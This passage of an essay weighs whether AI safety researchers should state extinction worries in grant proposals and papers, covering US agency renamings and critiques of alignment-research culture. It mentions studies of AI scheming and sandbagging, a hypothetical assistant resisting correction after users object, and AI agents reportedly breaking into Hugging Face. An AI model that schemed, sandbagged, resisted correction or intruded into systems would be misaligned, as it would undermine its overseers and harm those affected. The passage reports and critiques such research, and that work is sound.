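The renaming reduced attention to bias more than attention to catastrophic risk. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He didn't name extinction or loss of control, but an applicant could use his sentence to justify studying either.

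In the United States, a former senior Commerce Department official complained to Axios (2025) about being "allergic" to the word safety. Soon afterwards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the American AI Safety Institute, issued new guidance to scientists working with the institute. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) cites a Wired report that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's members, and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". A scientist who hoped to join would probably have avoided the phrase "AI safety", though NIST did not forbid anyone to use it.

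In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the organisation's main role was more or less unchanged.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. According to Brookings, the administration told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its framework for managing AI risks. The list didn't include extinction or catastrophe. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an executive order from the same day called diversity policies and related ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI".

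This complicates the usual advice to replace a remote catastrophe with a present-day harm. Suppose an applicant in 2023 wrote about misinformation because they worried that "loss of control" sounded like science fiction. Scientific reviewers would probably have been more comfortable, since misinformation was the AI problem that most worried researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Two years later, the same substitution would have replaced a phrase that wasn't on the administration's list with one that was. The Los Angeles and Illinois team's promise to prevent "bias and discrimination" would have become awkward in the same way.

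### The changes of 2026

NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, as the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop described the renaming as part of the same shift under President Trump. NIST expected much of the group's earlier work to continue but wanted it to do more on innovation, investment and "economically beneficial adoption".

The renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation also kept testing advanced models, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Softer wording may have helped keep the work going, but it didn't protect the center's independence.

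On 29 September 2026, Trump went further and ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law permits (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). For the time being, the new term covers the same technologies as the old legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials had 60 days to work out a new definition (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, the testing centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been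 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An applicant who tells a US agency that a superintelligence might escape human control could now seem to mean any existing chatbot. It would be clearer to write "systems far more capable than people". The order applies only to the executive branch, but applicants often copy the terms they find in a call for proposals.

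The term "alignment" has fared better in official use. On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) says the accord calls on companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their most advanced models during training and deployment. An applicant can now cite a White House document for the importance of alignment, but the official vocabulary could change again before a grant ends. NSF's larger grants could last four years, and the testing centre kept each of its first two names for less time than that.

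Neutral wording can therefore protect a proposal from two kinds of reader. A sceptical scientist thinks the evidence for catastrophe is weak, and better evidence might change their mind. An official who removes "safety" from a list of skills may have no opinion about the evidence, so adding a citation won't help, but writing "reliability" instead of "safety" might. If an American proposal from these years gives only a present-day motive, the applicant may have been worried about reviewers, politicians or neither.

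There is less evidence that this pressure affected grant decisions. The documented changes are to agency names, a NIST framework and the guidance for one institute's partners. None of them shows that an NSF reviewer marked down a proposal for containing the words "AI safety".

### One proposal for three funders

Suppose the filing team has run only a small pilot and wants money for the full study. Every version of its proposal could begin with the same three sentences:

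> In 50 pilot tests, the user asked our office assistant for a folder other than the one they had opened last. The assistant used the last-opened folder in 46 of them. It handled menus and permission prompts without trouble. We will measure how often assistants learn such a rule, whether they repeat the mistake after users object, and whether more varied training prevents it.

The team would then finish the paragraph with a different reason for each funder.

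| Funder | Rest of the opening paragraph |
|---|---|
| A foundation concerned with existential risk | "We worry that a far more capable system could pursue a wrong goal just as competently, resist correction and cause human extinction. We want to learn whether this failure becomes easier or harder to correct as assistants improve." |
| A funder concerned with severe risks | "Companies are giving AI agents access to more of their systems. An agent that competently follows a rule nobody intended could do severe damage there, and we want to learn how to find such rules before release." |
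| A public science agency | "Training can reward the intended rule and a wrong one equally, so an assistant may pass every test and still fail in use. We want to learn when this happens and how developers can rule it out." |

The same team can have all three reasons. The second version suits the AI Security Institute better than one about lost documents would, because it connects the failure to damage inside an organisation and doesn't imply that misfiling is itself a national security problem.

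For the Future of Life Institute, the team would have to add to the first version an explanation of what it expects to learn about more capable systems. It could run the same tests on a weaker and a stronger assistant and compare how often each repeats the mistake after a user objects. If the stronger assistant were harder to correct, the team would have some evidence that the problem grows with capability. The team should also say in advance that it would have less reason to worry if the stronger assistant were easier to correct, and that it would accept that result.

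The team should include this comparison in all three proposals or admit that it is proposing two different projects. Otherwise the foundation would be paying for an experiment that the agency did not know about, and the facts would no longer be the same in every proposal.

The agency version needs the most technical detail. Under NSF's 2023 rules, the team would have had to define safe filing and allow for error. The team might call an assistant safe if it misfiles fewer than 1% of documents, and require 95% confidence in that claim. If the assistant made no mistakes in *n* independent tests, the team could make the claim once 0.99ⁿ fell below 0.05, which takes 299 tests. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. NSF asked for test environments that were realistic but "appropriately pessimistic", so the team should include many cases where the last-opened folder is the wrong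 one.

### When selecting a reason becomes a misstatement

It is normal for grant applicants to choose which of their true reasons to give. The application becomes false when the team adds a claim that it doesn't believe or that contradicts other versions of the application. Whether it is honest to leave out the most important reason is a separate, harder question.

| Application | Selection | Misstatement |
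|---|---|---|
| To a science agency | "Users need assistants that follow filing instructions." | "Our only aim is to stop assistants losing documents." |
| To an existential-risk foundation | "This may help us understand a failure that could contribute to extinction." | "Solving misfiling would greatly reduce the risk of extinction." |
| To a partner of NIST in 2025 | "We study whether assistants reliably follow instructions." | "We will reduce ideological bias in AI." |

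The first misstatement denies the applicant's worry about extinction. The second exaggerates the connection in order to please a funder that wants one. Applicants who have never worried about extinction may be especially tempted to write it. The third cites a political priority unrelated to the filing study.

Much the same applies in conversation. If a programme officer asks whether the team is interested in existential risk, the team can answer briefly but can't truthfully say no.

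Funders' written rules deal more with work and results than with motives. At NSF, researchers who submit annual and final reports certify that the contents are "accurate and complete". A complete report on the filing study would presumably include a test in which the assistant kept repeating its mistake after users objected, even if the team had hoped for a milder result. The rule doesn't seem to require researchers to describe their private worries.

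The proposal also becomes part of an NSF award. A team that won money to measure misfiling and then spent it on testing whether assistants deceive their users would have misdescribed the project, even if its opening paragraph was truthful. If the team already intends to run those tests, it should include them in the plan. It can accurately describe them as tests of whether the assistant reports its own actions correctly, without explaining how AI could cause extinction. NSF also publishes a short report on each project's outcomes exactly as the researchers submit it, so anyone who compares it with the proposal could notice a change of subject.

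The Future of Life Institute asks for a more personal commitment. Fellows must confirm that they are aware of its opinion that moving to a company "racing to build" AGI, without pushing for strong binding regulation, does humanity more harm than good. If they take such a job within two years of finishing, they agree to give half of their gross pay to charity. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A student can truthfully confirm being aware of the opinion without sharing it. But a student who signs while planning to join one of these companies and keep the money is making a false promise, which is worse than leaving the motive out of a paper's introduction.

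## Whether leaving the motive out is honest and whether it works

Suppose the filing team publishes its study with an introduction about lost documents, and a reader later learns that the team did the work because it worries about human extinction. The reader may feel misled, but whether the team misled them depends on what it wrote and on what it said if anyone asked.

### Omission, a secondary reason and denial

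Authors omit a motive when they don't mention it. They give a secondary reason when they offer one that is true but mattered less to them, such as the trouble misfiled documents cause. They deny a motive when a reviewer or colleague asks about extinction and they say it had nothing to do with the work.

Denying the motive is a lie, and it is wrong even without a special rule about papers. Few scientific rules cover leaving a motive out or giving a secondary one. Research misconduct rules deal mainly with invented data, altered results and plagiarism, disclosure rules mostly with money, and funders' accuracy rules with the work done.

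There are good reasons to leave the motive out. Anyone with the assistant and the test documents can repeat the filing study, and the count of misfiled documents won't depend on what the team was afraid of. Motives are also hard to report accurately. In an August 2022 forum exchange about academic safety research, a commenter pointed out that a paper may exist partly because the problem was interesting, it suited a particular student, and someone had thoughts about safety. Each coauthor may have a different mix of motives. Readers also don't expect an introduction to mention other common motives, such as wanting a better job, which most researchers share.

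A secondary reason can still mislead, depending on the phrasing. If a team writes "We did this study because users lose documents", most readers will assume that is the main reason. That impression is false if the team would have dropped the project had it cared only about documents. The team can avoid this by writing "one reason we study this", or by describing the problem rather than its own motives. "Competent misfiling is harder to notice than a crash", for example, is a claim about assistants that stays true whatever the team wanted.

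In 2021, Hendrycks and three colleagues published a paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He and a coauthor later explained in a blog post that the paper was for academics, many of whom wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post then discussed how many of the same problems relate to existential risk. So the paper left that discussion out on purpose, but Hendrycks didn't need its readers to stay unaware of it. An author who would be embarrassed if readers found such a post has more reason to worry about the omission.

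### The case for stating it

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote about extinction openly and at length. In the preface, they said they knew of no technical research agenda that had done so, and suggested four causes:

- The problem involves too many people, present and future, for one researcher to take on easily.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
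- Most of the relevant work also bears on smaller problems, which make more concrete examples.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, which puts some academics off.

Only the last of these involves embarrassment. Many authors who left extinction out may simply have been following convention or choosing the clearest example.

Critch and Krueger named extinction specifically, rather than catastrophe in general, because they thought that discussions in computer science go better with a concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees is important. Milder wording is usually assumed to make discussion easier, but they are partly right, since people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe but not about what "everyone dies" means. However, a reviewer who agrees that extinction would be terrible may still think AI won't cause it.

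Critch raises the same concern about vague words in a separate essay, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He uses "AI safety" for avoiding any risk from AI systems, including self-driving car crashes, and "AI existential safety" for preventing risks at least as serious as extinction. He concedes that the broader term may help to build coalitions, but thinks people shouldn't treat the two as synonyms. He has since called "AI safety" a euphemism and something of a dog whistle (a phrase with a second meaning that only some listeners recognize) when people use it to mean existential safety.

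This is a good objection to an author who writes "safety" and privately means "extinction", but it applies less well to one whose stated concern about misfiling is the real one. *What Is AI Safety?* defines the field to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, the filing team could call its work AI safety even if lost documents were the only harm it addressed.

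The August 2022 exchange shows that sympathetic readers can struggle to work out a motive that papers leave out. It followed a forum post that summarised the work of many alignment researchers but left out several academics. One commenter said that people in AI safety ought to be able to read between the lines of academic papers. Another had spent about two hours trying to do so the day before, using academic papers and websites. They could summarise the work quite quickly but struggled to find out why anyone had done it. Two others agreed that this was difficult.

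Someone else in the exchange objected to making readers guess at all. They wrote that authors in academic machine learning are expected to explain why the reader should care, and they saw no reason for safety research to be different. If the explanation wouldn't fit in the paper, the author could write a blog post.

Strictly, this is an argument for explaining why a result matters, not why the authors wanted it. A team that had only ever cared about documents could still write a paragraph on how misfiling relates to loss of control, and the reader who had spent two hours searching would have found it just as useful as a statement of the team's motive.

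### The case for leaving it out

One commenter in the exchange rejected the search for motives. They wrote that a lot of research could help with existential risk even though nobody did it for that reason, and that some of it is more relevant than research by people motivated by that risk. They wanted the community to judge work by its technical content, partly because funders would need to do so to support many more researchers.

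Critch's essay supports this, even though he is the strongest advocate of explicit language. He scored ten research areas for how much new work in each would help existential safety. Six of the scores were:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for combining many people's preferences) | 7/10 |
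| Fairness | 6/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1/10 |

He rates fairness highly because of its effect on regulation. Governments find it hard to demand something that companies can call impossible. The demand looks reasonable if computer scientists have already published a way to meet it. Each success also makes it easier to govern AI in other respects.

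Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they date from 2020. But if they are roughly right, a researcher who studies fairness because she dislikes biased loan decisions may do more to prevent extinction than one who studies robustness because he fears extinction. Motivation statements would then be a poor basis for choosing papers. The filing study, which tests an assistant in situations unlike its training, would rank near the bottom of Critch's list.

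Another commenter in the exchange thought researchers were often deluded about how much good their work would do, and preferred an outsider's assessment. A sincere motive is weak evidence that the work will be useful, so readers lose less than they might think when an author leaves the motive out. They do lose something if nobody else ever explains how the work relates to catastrophic risk.

### Whether naming extinction shuts people out

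In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh give a different reason for restraint. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk could make some researchers feel shut out, lead the public to think the field is concerned only with extinction, and turn people who doubt the risk against safety measures in general.

They support their view of the field with a literature review. On 1 November 2023 they finished searching two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666 unique papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening the titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383, or about 14%.

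Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. The researchers conclude that safety research covers far more than extinction and has much in common with safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

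The review supports that conclusion, but its search terms affected the proportions. "Robust" is a standard word for classifiers that cope with noisy data, so searching for it was bound to find many papers on noise. As its authors acknowledge, the review also leaves out forums and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing.

Another reason Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count is a poor guide to motives is that it relied on what papers stated. They excluded papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI, but they could not distinguish an author who left out or recast a motive from one who never had it. One of their 11 starting papers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", deliberately set superintelligence aside.

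Counting papers also can't show that anyone felt excluded or misled. That would require asking members of the public and researchers who left the field or decided not to join it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present the three harms as possible drawbacks, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The harms would come from defining the whole field by extinction, which one team doesn't do by explaining its own reason in an introduction. If the team writes "one reason we study this", it leaves room for everyone else's reasons.

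### Shared motives and biased results

A shared fear could also affect what researchers think they see. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise this possibility about studies of AI "scheming", which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

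Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Researchers tended to record the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right ones. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was a 16-sign request for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his findings.

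Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming, because most safety researchers are worried about powerful AI and a small, close community writes most of the papers. They criticize a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) because researchers had told or trained the models to do badly, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. They also criticize a chess study for counting unexpected moves as hacking, since those could just have been bad moves. And they point out that a model sounds alarming when it wavers between finishing its task and shutting down, but would not if it were wavering between two desserts.

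These are fair criticisms of the studies, but they don't show that fear caused the faults. Researchers without this fear also leave out control groups and lead with their most striking example because it gets attention. To show that the motive made a difference, someone would need to compare worried and unworried researchers working on the same question. The criticisms also don't settle whether AI systems misbehave. A year later, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, though that doesn't make up for the lack of a control group in an earlier study.

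In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues examine the AI safety community's forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They contend that these sustain one another in a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". If they are right, colleagues who share an author's convictions are not enough of a check on the author's results. But explaining how a community came to its beliefs doesn't show which of them are false.

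The history of ape research suggests that if authors declared their fears, it wouldn't do much to help readers allow for bias. Everyone knew what the ape researchers hoped for, and Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla called Koko, openly called herself Koko's mother. Terrace had the same hopes as his colleagues, but he kept complete records and counted, which allowed him to correct the field.

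Summerfield and colleagues therefore recommend better methods rather than disclosure of motives. They want control conditions, proper statistics and less language that attributes beliefs to models. They also suggest pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results, and adversarial collaboration, in which people who expect opposite results design a study together.

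A reader who knew that the filing team feared extinction still wouldn't know how much to discount a misfiling rate of 90%. But they could look harder at the judgements that fear might affect, such as whether a repeated mistake counts as resistance to correction. The team could help more by asking people who don't know its hypothesis to label the transcripts.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that many researchers may privately worry only about future models and not believe that today's are scheming, but they note that almost all the papers are worded as if current models already scheme. If they are right, those papers have a worse honesty problem than a missing motive. A reader can use the filing results without knowing why the team wanted them, but an overstated result gives the reader a false belief about what the paper is meant to measure.

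### What neutral wording gains and loses

Authors who leave extinction out usually expect to gain readers, as Hendrycks did. In the August 2022 exchange, a commenter defended the academics whose motives were hard to find by noting that each had more than 1,000 citations and half had more than 10,000. Papers that don't explain a connection to existential risk can therefore reach a large audience. But these were established professors, and nobody knows how many citations they would have had if every introduction had included a paragraph on extinction. The ratings that Gates and Burns collected also provide some support for leaving extinction out, but they are no more conclusive.

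There is even less evidence that neutral wording reduces trust later. The people who mocked Ngo's paper treated its technical language as a disguise, but they were already hostile. Much of the distrust academics report is about views that safety researchers state openly. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote that unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to place its users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know little but are very confident. That is a reason to argue carefully, whether or not a paper mentions extinction.

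An experimenter could test the effect on trust by giving two groups the filing paper with its neutral introduction. A week later, one group would read a companion post about extinction, and both would rate how much they trusted the measurements. A third group could read a version that mentioned extinction from the start. If trust fell only among people who learned of the motive late, authors would have a practical reason to disclose it early.

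There is better evidence that silence makes concern look rarer than it is. In 2020, Critch and Krueger pointed out the silence of research agendas and cited the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. Readers could not have learned this from the research agendas alone.

It is less certain that silence makes researchers misjudge one another. The main evidence is the misjudgements that Michael and colleagues found among language researchers, but those weren't about extinction. Critch and Krueger cite a possible parallel in climate science, where some scholars argue that researchers understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist.

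They list poor discussion of existential risk as a danger in its own right, and they want someone to track whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views. But they also list alarmism among the things that could spoil the discussion. If every paper about a filing assistant warned of extinction, readers would soon learn to skip the warning, even in papers where it was justified.

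### Writing only for people who already agree

Some researchers never face the choice, because they publish on forums where nearly everyone shares the motive and they can state it in full. In 2023 Krueger described asking such researchers why they didn't submit to machine learning conferences. He reported their three excuses and added a cynical thought of his own, that keeping research inside a small community protects the people who did it, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody with more skill turns up to show that they were wrong. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of planning this, but he concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders can read.

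Several people who replied thought that getting work into conferences was not worth the effort. One estimated that it would cut some researchers' real progress by half or more. He had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. He believed that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on journal articles, because he contacted them himself. When he wrote to researchers whose papers he had studied, they sometimes told him he might be the first outsider to have read their work in detail.

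Another commenter answered that publication is a public good. Suppose a paper takes its author 100 extra hours and saves 50 strangers 10 hours each. The strangers save 500 hours in total, but the author notices only the 100. Authors can therefore judge correctly how much time publishing takes them and still publish less than the field needs.

People describe fairly concrete losses. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason, while others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough even to call it wrong. Transformer reports a related complaint from researchers in natural language processing, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured how much work is wasted.

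If the filing team wrote only for a forum, it could say exactly what it feared, but it might never hear from the sceptic who thinks the assistant just has a bad default setting. Even some of Krueger's critics saw value in posting work on a preprint server, which can be done without waiting for reviewers. Moderators there had reportedly rejected hastily converted forum posts, so the team would still have to describe its methods and compare its results with earlier work, which is much of what Krueger was asking for.
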